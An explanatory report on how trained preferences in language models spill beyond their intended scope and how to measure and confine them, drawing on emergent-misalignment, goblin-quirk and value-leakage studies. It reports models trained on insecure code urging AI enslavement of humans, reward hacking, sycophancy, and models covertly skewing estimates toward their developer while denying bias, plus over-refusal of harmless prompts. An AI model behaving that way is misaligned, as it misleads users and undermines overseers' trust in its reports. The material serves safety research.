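# Training techniques that keep instilled preferences context-sensitive

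## What a trained preference is and why it spills over

Developers first train a language model on large amounts of text, then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and keep to a certain manner. This further training also adds preferences, such as for short answers over long ones or for one programming framework over another. An *instilled preference* is a tendency, added by training, to favour one kind of answer or solution. The term describes which answers a model gives and how often, and implies nothing about what the model wants or feels.

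A developer usually wants such a preference to hold in some situations and not in others. Its *scope* is the set of situations where the developer wants it, and *spill-over* is the change that preference training causes outside that scope.

Suppose the developer of a coding assistant reasonably wants it to favour Python's standard library (the modules that ship with the language) over third-party packages, which can break, fall out of maintenance or carry malicious code. The developer trains the model on a few thousand everyday requests, such as reading a data file or parsing a date, and every sample answer uses the standard library. Later, a user asks the assistant how to encrypt customer records. Python's standard library offers hash functions and secure random numbers but no general-purpose cipher, and security engineers routinely advise people against writing their own cryptography because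 they are unlikely to notice its flaws. The assistant should recommend a well-reviewed package, but it writes its own cipher out of hash functions instead. The *starting model*, meaning the model before preference training, would have recommended the package.

### Three ways to train a preference

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer pairs each prompt with a response for the model to imitate and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make those responses more probable. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the model assigns to response y after prompt x. For the coding assistant, every y is a solution built on the standard library.

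Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used version, has the loss −log σ(β[r(chosen) − r(rejected)]), where r is the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the starting model's, β is a constant that scales the difference, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model raises the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. Developers often run SFT first and then preference optimisation, which *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) treats as the standard two-stage process.

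In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Any other features those answers share also become more likely, even if nobody meant to reward them.

### Why the data leave the scope open

The coding assistant's training could teach it either to always use the standard library or to use it when it suits the task. If the library suited the task in every training request, both rules would produce the same answers on the training set and therefore the same loss. The developer couldn't distinguish them by computing anything on the training data, because they differ only on prompts like the one about encryption, which the loss doesn't cover.

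Switching methods does not help by itself. If the standard-library answer is the chosen one in every DPO pair, or if RL covers only tasks that the standard library handles well, the same tie remains. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point for SFT under a fixed system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message). The loss averages over responses under that one prompt and does not constrain what the model does under any other.

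The classic demonstration uses the video game CoinRun, in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go to the end" earned the same reward. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random spot, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a repeat of the experiment that also varied the coin's position during training. Agents that had seen coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level collected coins placed anywhere in the level, so a modest amount of variation was enough to make them pursue the coin instead of the end.

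A language model should have an advantage over the game agent because it has already read a great deal about why home-made encryption is a bad idea, and its starting version gets the question right. But training changes weights that many kinds of answer share, so training the model to prefer the standard library on questions about files may also change its answer about encryption. Where the training data do not settle the answer, the outcome depends on the starting model and on which solutions the training procedure reaches most easily. The evidence on the second factor, which comes from models trained on bad behaviour, is discouraging. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found the general solution measurably more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different learning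 schedules on one narrow dataset, looking for runs that fitted the data as well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong examples.

### The goblin case

A harmless quirk in ChatGPT shows this process in a commercial product. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) traces how the company's models came to use goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The company did not find this alarming at the time.

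Mentions of the creatures increased with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found that goblins were concentrated in one of the personalities ChatGPT users could pick. This personality, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be a playful and unapologetically nerdy mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response under Nerdy as elsewhere.

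OpenAI then compared answers from RL training that contained the creature words with answers to the same tasks that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited. Rewarding goblins was an unintended by-product of rewarding playfulness.

So far, the preference stays within its scope. But OpenAI also tracked goblin mentions during training with and without the Nerdy prompt, and they rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both cases. If mentions tripled under the prompt, they roughly tripled without it too, but from a much lower level. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, so in one sense the training did mark the scope, but it included no signal against mentioning goblins outside it.

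Training the model on its own output then reinforced the tic. Rewarded answers contained the tic, so the model produced it more often. Some of those outputs went into the data for later supervised fine-tuning, where they served as examples of good writing and led the model to mention goblins even more. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate. By this stage, the examples had their effect even without the Nerdy prompt.

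OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 even though it never launched with a Nerdy mode. For Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI relied on an instruction. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans talk of these animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". OpenAI had to specify when such talk was appropriate because training had not taught the model this limit.

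All of this comes from OpenAI's own account, which gives proportions rather than absolute rates. OpenAI infers the transfer from two curves that rose together. Zhao and colleagues tested this in a controlled experiment. They fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, on answers to everyday questions, and every answer mentioned a goblin. Each fine-tuning run used a single system prompt. When that prompt was the generic "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Qwen mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under other prompts. For Llama, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%.

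When the training prompt was more distinctive, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt. With the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the whole prompt, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. This seems to conflict with what happened at OpenAI, but a further experiment suggests one way to reconcile the two results. The researchers first trained the goblin habit into a model with no system prompt, then trained it again under a specific prompt. The table gives averages over three such prompts.

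| Goblin training | Rate under the training prompt | Rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| First with no system prompt, then under the specific one | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Zhao and colleagues explain this by a default persona, the model's ordinary assistant manner, which influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training that changes the default affects all of that behaviour, while training under a prompt far from the default stays more local. Commercial models go through many rounds of training, and if reused outputs had already introduced goblins into the default, a later reward under the Nerdy prompt would have spread easily to other prompts. This is only a plausible reading, since OpenAI used RL and the controlled study used SFT. The explanation suggests that goblins would spread most readily if the coding assistant's developer trained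 the preference under a plain, general-purpose prompt.

### Emergent misalignment

Goblin training produced more goblins, but training on a narrow behaviour can also produce a different kind of behaviour. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every response contained an undisclosed security hole. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks. In response to questions unrelated to code, it also told users that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and suggested a hitman to someone tired of her husband.

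*Emergent misalignment* is broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad example. To measure it, the researchers asked the model eight open-ended questions many times, discarded incoherent answers, and had another copy of GPT-4o score the rest for harm. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original gave none. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

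Two control experiments narrow down the cause. Models trained in nearly the same way on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained on the same insecure code did not become misaligned to a similar degree when the user in the examples had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Because the code was identical, Betley and colleagues suspect that the intent implied by the examples matters. As in the coding assistant's case, two rules fit the training data, here "write insecure code" and "be the sort of assistant that harms its users". OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes the effect in terms of personas, types of character that a model picks up from its training text, and reports that an internal feature corresponding to a misaligned persona controls the effect.

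### Spill-over from matters of taste

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, found that training on harmless preferences can cause emergent misalignment, as training on insecure code does. The experiment followed from the observation that models already misaligned by training on lies, medical disinformation or reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) tended to express unpopular tastes in art, music and atmosphere. Woodruff tested the reverse by training GPT-4.1 on such tastes alone. In each example, a user asks an open question about aesthetics and the model answers with something most people dislike. Nothing in the data is harmful or disobedient, but the trained model still gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time, on average, to the questions from the original work on emergent misalignment.

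Woodruff tested whether the model became misaligned only because it had learned to voice strong opinions, which assistants normally avoid. A control dataset of popular tastes, stated in the same contexts and with the same force, caused notably less misalignment. Woodruff also lengthened the answers so that the model could explain itself, and varied how strongly it spoke. Unpopular tastes still caused misalignment when the model stated them mildly and at length. The results held on a second model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Woodruff concludes that the tastes cause misalignment because they are unpopular.

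Readers of the note reasonably objected that a model that has merely learned to say unpopular things might score as misaligned, since an answer like selling fake designer handbags is unpopular as well as wrong. Another reader replied that several of the standard questions ask for advice and that the judge looks for objectively harmful answers, which partly answers the objection. A different suggestion was that the model had learned to play someone who gives perverse answers for effect, and that training on odd tastes confessed with embarrassment would distinguish this from sincere eccentricity. Woodruff's mild versions are close to that test but not the same.

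The coding assistant is probably closer to the popular-taste control, because many respectable programmers prefer the standard library. But if the developer's training data include home-made ciphers, those examples would look much like the insecure code that Betley and colleagues used.

Other experiments with ordinary preferences have had more mixed results. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned the model Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a helpful human character gives good advice about spreadsheets. The character never voices any dislike, but the narrator hints at it by describing their fingers and posture. Afterwards the assistant was less likely to choose a spreadsheet task when the alternative was emotional support. A mild preference conveyed through body language in fiction thus affected explicit choices in chat, a setting very different from the training data.

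Terry (2026), in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to name sports teams from the American South as its favourites and another to name teams from coastal states, using just under a hundred examples each. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Both models' answers to nine political questions changed, sometimes by a lot, but they changed in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. For example, the original model rated its support for gay marriage at 9 out of 9 with near certainty, while both new models occasionally answered 1. When asked to explain an extreme answer, the new models sometimes contradicted it or produced gibberish. Terry suggests that they may have learned to express opinions at all, or may simply have lost some coherence. A developer would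 have to rule out lost coherence before concluding that a trained preference had spread.

A preference can also distort what a model presents as fact. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's summary of the 2026 paper *Value Leakage*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower estimate of the chance that the AI bubble would pop when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic than when the company was OpenAI. The model mostly did not disclose this influence. The experiment does not trace the preference to a particular round of training, but a coding assistant with the same fault might exaggerate the risks of a package without mentioning that it prefers to avoid packages.

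### How far results on bad behaviour carry over

Most experiments on confining a trained behaviour use bad behaviour, partly because safety researchers did much of the work and bad behaviour is easy to count. The original GPT-4o never gave a misaligned answer to the eight questions, so any that appear after training result from it. The effect of training is harder to measure in the coding example, because the starting model already recommends the standard library some of the time and reasonable engineers disagree about how often it should.

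The training methods and the way the loss is computed are the same whether the response is malicious or harmless. Zhao and colleagues studied two harmless behaviours, goblins and concise reasoning, and two harmful ones, reward hacking and sycophancy (here, confirming a user's wrong answer). Averaged over the four, behaviours were more confined to the training prompt when that prompt was further from the model's default persona, with a correlation of 0.72 in Qwen and 0.59 in Llama. The strength of the relation varied between datasets.

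The sizes of the effects generalize much less well from one behavior to another. In the same study, models trained under specific prompts mentioned goblins in 0.4% of answers under other prompts, compared with 27.0% for reward hacking and 46.1% for sycophancy. Some of that gap may reflect how often the starting model already flattered users or gamed tests. Even so, a developer who used the reward-hacking rate to predict how far a stylistic quirk would spread would have greatly overestimated it.

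The persona explanation gives a further reason for caution. A preference for the standard library implies very little about a programmer's character, unlike inserting insecure code without comment. If emergent misalignment spreads because the examples suggest a malicious programmer, a remedy that works by removing that suggestion may have less effect when the examples suggest only a careful one. This would need to be tested directly, because results from insecure code cannot settle it.

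These percentages are also less reliable than they look. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points to evidence that the rate of emergent misalignment changes substantially when different judges or thresholds are used to score the same outputs, and it pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless control. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found at first that a handful of good examples removed the misalignment almost immediately. This effect turned out to depend largely on a difference in response length, and once the lengths were evened out, the models could become misaligned again. A low score may also hide *conditional misalignment*, which standard tests miss and which returns when a prompt resembles the training data.

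Even a perfect measurement of misalignment would not answer the developer's main question, because a model can score zero for misalignment on all eight questions about husbands and world domination and still write its own cipher. The goals also differ. A researcher loses nothing of value by stopping a model from ever writing insecure code, but the developer of the coding assistant wants to keep some of the trained preference. The model should still choose the standard library for dates and files, avoid it for encryption, and decide on the merits in the many cases between.

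## Deciding where the preference should hold and measuring spill-over

The developer of the coding assistant has to decide which requests call for the standard library before collecting any training data, because the data can teach the model that boundary only if someone has defined it. Deciding early also makes the later measurements more reliable, since a developer who defines a bad recommendation after seeing the trained model's answers can easily, even in good faith, choose a definition under which those answers are acceptable.

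### Writing down the scope

A useful scope states how much the preference is worth as well as where it applies. For the coding assistant it might start like this:

| Role of the preference | Example requests | What the assistant should recommend |
|---|---|---|
| It decides | Reading a CSV file, parsing a date, making a temporary folder | The standard library, even if a package would save a few lines |
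| It breaks ties | Parsing command-line options, where the library and a popular package both work well | The better tool for the job, or the standard library if they come out about equal |
| It yields | Encrypting records, linear algebra on large arrays | The package |

Examples alone leave it unclear whether the preference applies to many requests, so the developer adds rules. The assistant should always choose a package that is more secure or more correct, but never one that only saves ten lines of code. If the user has already chosen a package, the assistant works with it. For everything else, including JavaScript projects and questions unrelated to programming, the assistant should behave as the starting model did.

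Commercial models already have preferences that work like the middle row. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested three commercial models on skincare recommendations. When all the products had the same specifications, the models recommended well-known brands every time. A competitor's rating advantage of less than a tenth of a star was enough to end that dominance. So a preference can settle every tie and still carry almost no weight against evidence. The drawback is that false evidence can also override the preference, as marketing language that included fabricated clinical claims did in this test.

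### Three measures on three sets of prompts

The starting model is the baseline for every measure, and it already has preferences. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (2025) found that models rely heavily on widely adopted libraries. If the assistant picks the standard library for 50% of file-handling requests before training and 88% after, training accounts for only the difference of 38 percentage points.

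Retention needs a set of in-scope prompts, covering requests where the preference decides and requests where it breaks ties. It is the fraction of the wanted change that survives a mitigation:

retention = (rate with mitigation − starting rate) / (rate with plain preference training − starting rate)

If plain training raises the rate from 50% to 88% and training with a mitigation raises it to 80%, retention is 30 of 38 percentage points, or 79%.

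Measuring spill-over requires prompts on which the model's behaviour should not have changed. For each kind of prompt, spill-over is the trained model's rate of some behaviour minus the starting model's rate. The obvious behaviour to count is avoiding dependencies in JavaScript projects, but developers should also count less closely related behaviours. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026), which concerns ordinary preferences, reports that training models towards each of 15 different values made their language more human-like, more validating and more sycophantic. A developer who tested only for dependency habits would miss such a change.

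The clear-loss rate is the share of prompts with a clearly better rival, such as the encryption request, on which the model still recommends the favoured option. The developer reports how much this rate rises over the starting model's. These prompts also lie outside the scope, but they belong in a separate set because mistakes on them harm users the most and would barely affect the average of a large spill-over set.

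None of the test prompts should appear in the training data. If the training used a special system prompt, the developer should run all three sets with and without it, as OpenAI did when it tracked how often its models mentioned goblins.

### The preference as a shift in log-odds

A simple choice model shows how training on easy cases can reach the clear losses. It is an illustration and does not come from measurements of any trained assistant. Let q be the favoured option's quality advantage over its best rival, in arbitrary units, so that q is negative when the rival is better. Let p be the probability that the model recommends the favoured option. Then

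log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bq

Here b is the weight of quality in the choice, and a is the preference, the push towards the favoured option when quality is equal.

If b is 1 and training raises a from 0 to 2, the model recommends the favoured option 88% of the time at equal quality, up from 50%. When the option is 4 units worse, the rate rises from 1.8% to 11.9%. The second increase is smaller in percentage points, but the odds rise by the same factor in both cases, e² or about 7.4. The preference is now worth a/b = 2 units of quality everywhere, so the model is indifferent when the rival is exactly 2 units better.

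A context-sensitive shift would raise *a* only inside the scope. Training might also raise both *a* and *b*, so that the model favours the standard library more when the options are tied but responds more sharply to a better rival. The table compares these two shifts with the uniform shift.

| Rival's lead | Starting model (a = 0, b = 1) | Uniform shift (a = 2, b = 1) | Steeper slope (a = 2, b = 1.5) | Shift only for leads up to 1 unit (b = 1) |
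|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 units | 50% | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 1 unit | 27% | 73% | 62% | 73% |
| 2 units | 12% | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| 4 units | 1.8% | 11.9% | 1.8% | 1.8% |

A developer who tests only ties can't tell the three trained models apart. A test of only ties and extreme cases would also miss that the steeper slope more than doubles the rate when the rival leads by 2 units. The test prompts therefore need to include gaps of several sizes.

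The equation is a simplification, since real quality is not a single number and a real model's curve may be less smooth, but it is useful for interpreting results. A log-odds shift of similar size at every quality gap suggests that the training has not taught the model when to stop applying the preference.

### How many prompts the sets need

Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. With one yes-or-no answer per prompt from each model, the number of prompts is roughly

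n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the two rates. It depends heavily on where the rates lie:

| Change to detect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| Clear-loss rate from 1.8% to 11.9% | about 95 |
| Clear-loss rate from 2% to 5% | about 590 |
| In-scope rate of 88% against 85%, for two mitigations | about 2,030 |
| Any rate from 50% to 53% | about 4,350 |

A developer who sees no clear losses at all in 300 independent prompts can conclude only that the true rate is probably below 1%.

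A developer needs fewer prompts than these figures suggest if both models get the same ones. Some prompts lead any model to favour the standard library more than others do, and this variation largely cancels when the developer subtracts one model's score from the other's on each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls this a free reduction in variance, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends it generally. In Miller's worked example, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5 and no sampling randomness, and detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 independent questions. Sampling answers adds noise, and with Miller's illustrative figure for that noise, the same formula gives about 3,900 questions with one answer each, or about 1,260 with ten answers each. To detect changes of a few points, a developer should therefore expect to write several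 hundred to a few thousand prompts per set. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, does this calculation and corrects for multiple comparisons, which matters here because comparing five techniques on three measures gives fifteen chances of a false alarm.

Rewordings of one request are not independent prompts, because twenty versions of the encryption question mostly measure the model's view of encryption. Miller found that accounting for related questions could more than triple the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average.

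Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, shows what a smaller test can detect. Kaplan studied bad behaviour, fine-tuning two small open models on subtly harmful medical advice and looking for changes elsewhere, such as a tendency to seek resources for themselves. Each main test had 30 questions in six wordings. When a model gave the good answer about 95% of the time, the self-interest test could detect a change of about 3 points. For models nearer the middle of the scale, the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points. When Kaplan asked every model every question twice, two samples from the same model typically differed by about 3 points on the self-interest test, so a developer who skips this check could easily mistake noise for spill-over.

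Kaplan mainly compared the harmful-advice model with one fine-tuned on correct advice, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself. The coding assistant's developer can make a similar comparison by training a second model on the same requests but with the starting model's own answers.

Test results can also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. After training on data that were 75% harmful, one of Kaplan's models scored 1.2 points lower on self-interest with reasoning on, which is within the noise, and 30.4 points lower with reasoning off. No one has shown that an ordinary preference can also show up in one mode but not the other, but a developer can easily check by running the three sets in every reasoning mode that customers can select.

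### The *Value Leakage* study

Counting recommendations misses a preference that affects what the model presents as fact. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) introduces tests for this. It defines value leakage as a model's values influencing its answer against what the user wants, and calls the leakage covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would think the answer unbiased. It studies preferences that commercial models already had, most of them harmless.

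The earlier example about investing in Anthropic comes from the study's AI Bubble test, which asks for the chance that the bubble will pop within five years. The researchers changed only the name of the company in which the user might invest, which was Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, DeepSeek or xAI. They collected 1,000 answers per model for each company in each of three wordings. Claude Opus 4.7's average estimate was 6.5 percentage points lower when the company was Anthropic, its developer, than the average for the other five companies. The gap was 3.2 points for Opus 4.8 and 2.3 for Opus 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent bias towards OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was biased against Google by about 1.2 points.

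The averages hide some variation between wordings. Opus 4.6 had a gap of about 3.5 points on two of the wordings and almost none on the third. Sampling a thousand answers to one wording gives a precise result for that wording but little evidence about others.

The company might legitimately matter, since a user asking about an investment in Anthropic may partly be asking about Anthropic's prospects. In a forum reply about *Value Leakage*, the researchers accept that models often read the question this way, but they say this explains all of Gemini's bias but not Claude's. That reading is also less plausible in their AGI Tweet test, where the company appears only as a tag on a tweet and the question is about any company.

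| Test | What the researchers varied | A main result |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Tweet | The company tagged in a tweet sceptical of language models, before a question about the chance that any company reaches human-level AI with them | Opus 4.7's estimate was about 3.2 points higher with Anthropic tagged |
| Job Offer | Which company employs the user and which one offers a duller, better-paid job; the user asks for relevant research | Claude Fable 5 cited a paper on reshaping one's job in 50% of answers when Anthropic made the offer and 15% when the user would be leaving Anthropic |
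| Donation Bet | Whether a high or a low estimate of, say, the number of spots on all giraffes sends money to a good cause | Opus 4.6 and 4.8 landed on the charitable side about 90% of the time, against an expected 50% |
| Choosing Activities | Pairs of leisure activities from which the model should pick at random | GPT-5.5's picks had a correlation of 0.82 with its stated preferences |
| Agentic Grading | Which model's name appears on each of four answers, all written by one model | On maths proofs, Claude Code picked answers labelled Claude Opus 3 37% of the time and those labelled GPT-4o 26% |

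To measure disclosure, the researchers had another model sort the written reasoning into four categories: admission of the bias, mention of a possible bias, no mention, and denial. The bias shows only in the distribution of answers, so no single answer can be proved biased. The researchers instead estimated how many answers must have been biased and assumed that as many of those as possible came with the most candid reasoning, which makes their figures for concealment lower limits.

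Disclosure varied widely between tests. In Donation Bet, Qwen and Gemini models often wrote openly that they were aiming for the charitable side. Claude models revised their estimates until the estimates crossed the threshold, while insisting that they were ignoring the threshold. In AI Bubble, Claude often mentioned a conflict of interest but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate, and in AGI Tweet, it mostly mentioned nothing. In Job Offer, most models raised a possible bias in under 1% of cases, but Fable 5 did so in 57.6% of its reasoning when Anthropic made the offer.

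A model that denies being biased is not necessarily lying. Betley and colleagues suggest that it may intend to be fair but lack the self-knowledge to notice that it is failing. Either way, the coding assistant's developer still has to compare its answers, because neither asking the assistant whether it is biased nor reading its reasoning can replace that comparison.

The study is a poor guide to which company's models are worst. The researchers developed most of the tests on Claude models, which probably selected for tests that Claude fails. A model could also score low because it lacks the preference rather than because it keeps the preference out of its answers. This second problem matters less for a developer who has instilled the preference and confirmed it on in-scope prompts.

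### Adapting the paired prompts

For the coding assistant, the developer varies where a tool comes from instead of the company's name. The developer invents two modules, X and Y, and describes their features, speed and known bugs. In one version of the prompt, X ships with Python and Y is a third-party package. In the other, the origins are swapped and nothing else changes.

This swap separates the preference from the judgement of quality. If X has quality advantage q, the choice model gives log-odds for X of bq + a when X is the standard module and bq − a when Y is. Half the difference between the two is a, the effect of the preference, and half their sum is bq, the effect of quality. Suppose X is 4 units worse and the model picks it 11.9% of the time with the favoured label and 0.25% of the time without. The log-odds are −2 and −6, so a is 2. The developer can repeat this at several quality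 gaps. If the model has learned the scope, the label should affect its choice when the modules are equal but not when one is clearly worse.

A second kind of pair follows AI Bubble and tests whether the preference distorts factual judgments. In both versions, the user shows the assistant the same 200 lines of code and asks how many bugs they probably contain, but the user describes the code as coming from the standard library in one version and from a package in the other. The standard library gets a lot of testing, so the label is legitimate evidence, and a gap between the two estimates doesn't by itself show distortion. The developer should also run both versions on the starting model and subtract its gap from the trained model's to isolate the effect of the training.

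Small changes in a prompt's wording can hide a preference completely. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that a thirty-token user prompt removed the sponsored-recommendation effect in all twelve models tested, except when the sponsored products were harmful. If every coding test prompt asks for a careful comparison of the options, the tests may miss a strong preference that the assistant shows when a user just asks for working code. Most of the test prompts should therefore look like real requests, which seldom ask for a comparison.

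### How judges go wrong

Thousands of answers are too many to grade by hand, so developers usually have another language model do it. They may be tempted to use the coding assistant itself or a closely related model, but that model may have the same preference. It could then rate a home-made cipher highly because it avoids dependencies.

Kaplan argues that a judge's faults mostly cancel in a before-and-after comparison, because the judge makes the same mistakes both times, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. That exception is likely to apply to an instilled preference. If a judge fails to count half of all clear losses, a rise from 1.8% to 11.9% would appear as a rise from 0.9% to about 6%. Adding prompts would reduce the noise but not this bias.

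Agentic Grading found that labels can bias judges. Telling the graders to load only the columns suitable for a fair assessment removed this bias for Claude Code but not for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Telling them to load only the questions and answers removed it for both. The developer should therefore hide from judges which model wrote each answer. Judges that read the code will still see the subject of the preference, such as whether the code imports a particular package.

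It is safer to have engineers, rather than the judge, decide which option is better. Before training, at least two engineers independently make that decision for each clear-loss prompt and give their reasons. If they disagree on a prompt, they remove it from the clear-loss set, though some of the removed prompts may work well as ties. Kaplan applied a similar rule, keeping only questions whose right answer no reasonable reviewer would dispute. The judge then only has to identify which option the assistant recommended. For code, a search of the import statements can often do this without a model.

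Even this simpler task needs checking by hand. Kaplan's automatic classifier agreed with reviewers 96% of the time when a reply took a clear position, but it forced replies that had misunderstood the question into one of the available categories. A coding judge needs a category for answers that recommend both options or neither.

The reference answers also go out of date. Python's standard library gained a module for time zones in version 3.9 and one for reading TOML configuration files in version 3.11. A third-party package was once the better choice for either task, but with a current version of Python, the correct answer to a prompt about one of them may be the standard library.

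## Adding cases where the favoured option loses

The coding assistant's everyday training requests fit two rules equally well: "always use the standard library" and "use it when it suits the task". A *counterexample* distinguishes the rules because it is a training case in which the favoured option is available but is the wrong choice. One is the request to encrypt customer records, which the assistant should answer with a well-reviewed package instead.

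Counterexamples work with all three kinds of preference training. In supervised fine-tuning, the sample answer uses the package. In DPO, the chosen answer uses the package and the rejected answer uses the home-made cipher. In RL, the developer adds tasks where using the package gets a higher reward.

### Building matched pairs

A request to encrypt data differs from a request to parse a date in topic, vocabulary and probably length, so a model trained on both could learn to recommend packages whenever a prompt mentions customers. The developer can prevent this by writing each counterexample as half of a matched pair, in which the two prompts are identical except for one fact that should reverse the choice.

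| Shared request | Version where the standard library wins | Version where the package wins |
|---|---|---|
| "Our nightly script saves customer records to a shared drive. Add a step so that…" | "…we can tell if anyone has changed the file." The answer uses Python's hmac module. | "…nobody else can read the file." The answer uses the cryptography package. |
| "Fit a straight line to our sensor readings. We have…" | "…200 of them." The answer uses Python's statistics module. | "…40 million, and we refit every minute." The answer uses NumPy, a package for fast arithmetic on arrays. |

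Both prompts in the first pair mention customers, files and a security worry, so the model can't use any of these to determine which answer is right. In the second pair, the developer can use the same two answers for both prompts and swap which one is chosen.

The fact that makes the favoured option lose should vary across domains. If every counterexample concerned cryptography, the model could learn "avoid the standard library for cryptography" and still process 40 million readings in a slow Python loop. The rules in the written scope are a good source of these facts, such as security, correctness, speed on large data and whether the user has already chosen a package.

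The set also needs near-ties, because a model that has seen only cases where one option is clearly better has no evidence about where the preference should stop. For example, a small command-line tool should use the standard library if a package would only save ten lines, but it should use the package if it must also complete commands when the user presses Tab, which the standard library's module does not offer. Pairs like this show the model how large an advantage must be to override the preference.

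Changing one fact often changes something else by accident, such as the length of the answer. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) deals with this problem in reward models, which score answers during RL. The method generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality that should matter, then adds pairs labelled as ties. In some of the ties, both answers are attached to a question that neither addresses. This trains a reward model that favours bullet points to give them no credit when the content is irrelevant. Like the coding assistant's training, this work concerns the ordinary quality of answers.

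The starting model can supply many of the answers, since it already recommends the package for encryption. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses this approach to teach models to answer harmless prompts that look like attempts to get round their safety training. The researchers drew four responses to each prompt from the model and kept the prompt if at least one was not a refusal. A model with 8 billion weights refused 17.5% of the time, and four draws kept 91% of the prompts. If every prompt had been equally likely to be refused, four draws would have kept more than 99.9%, so the refusals must have been concentrated on certain prompts. The method drops those prompts, although the model has the most to learn from them. The coding assistant's developer should therefore have engineers write the answers wherever the starting model never recommends the package.

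### The cost of ignoring context

Suppose a fraction f of the training decisions are counterexamples. A rule that ignores context has to give the favoured option the same probability p in every case. Its average loss per decision is

−(1 − f) ln p − f ln(1 − p)

This is lowest when p = 1 − f, and the loss is then the entropy of f:

H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

The unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithms are natural ones.

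| Share of counterexamples | Best fixed probability of the favoured option | Loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0 |
| 1% | 99% | 0.06 nats |
| 5% | 95% | 0.20 nats |
| 20% | 80% | 0.50 nats |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 nats |

A rule that uses the context can bring the loss close to zero at any value of f. With 5% counterexamples, ignoring the context leaves a loss of 0.20 nats per decision, which training can remove only by making the choice depend on something in the prompt. The same calculation applies to DPO, with a fixed margin between the two options in place of a fixed probability.

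The table also shows why a few counterexamples may achieve little if training stops early. With 5% counterexamples, the best rule that ignores context still recommends the standard library 95% of the time, including for encryption. The model can avoid this error only by learning to tell the cases apart.

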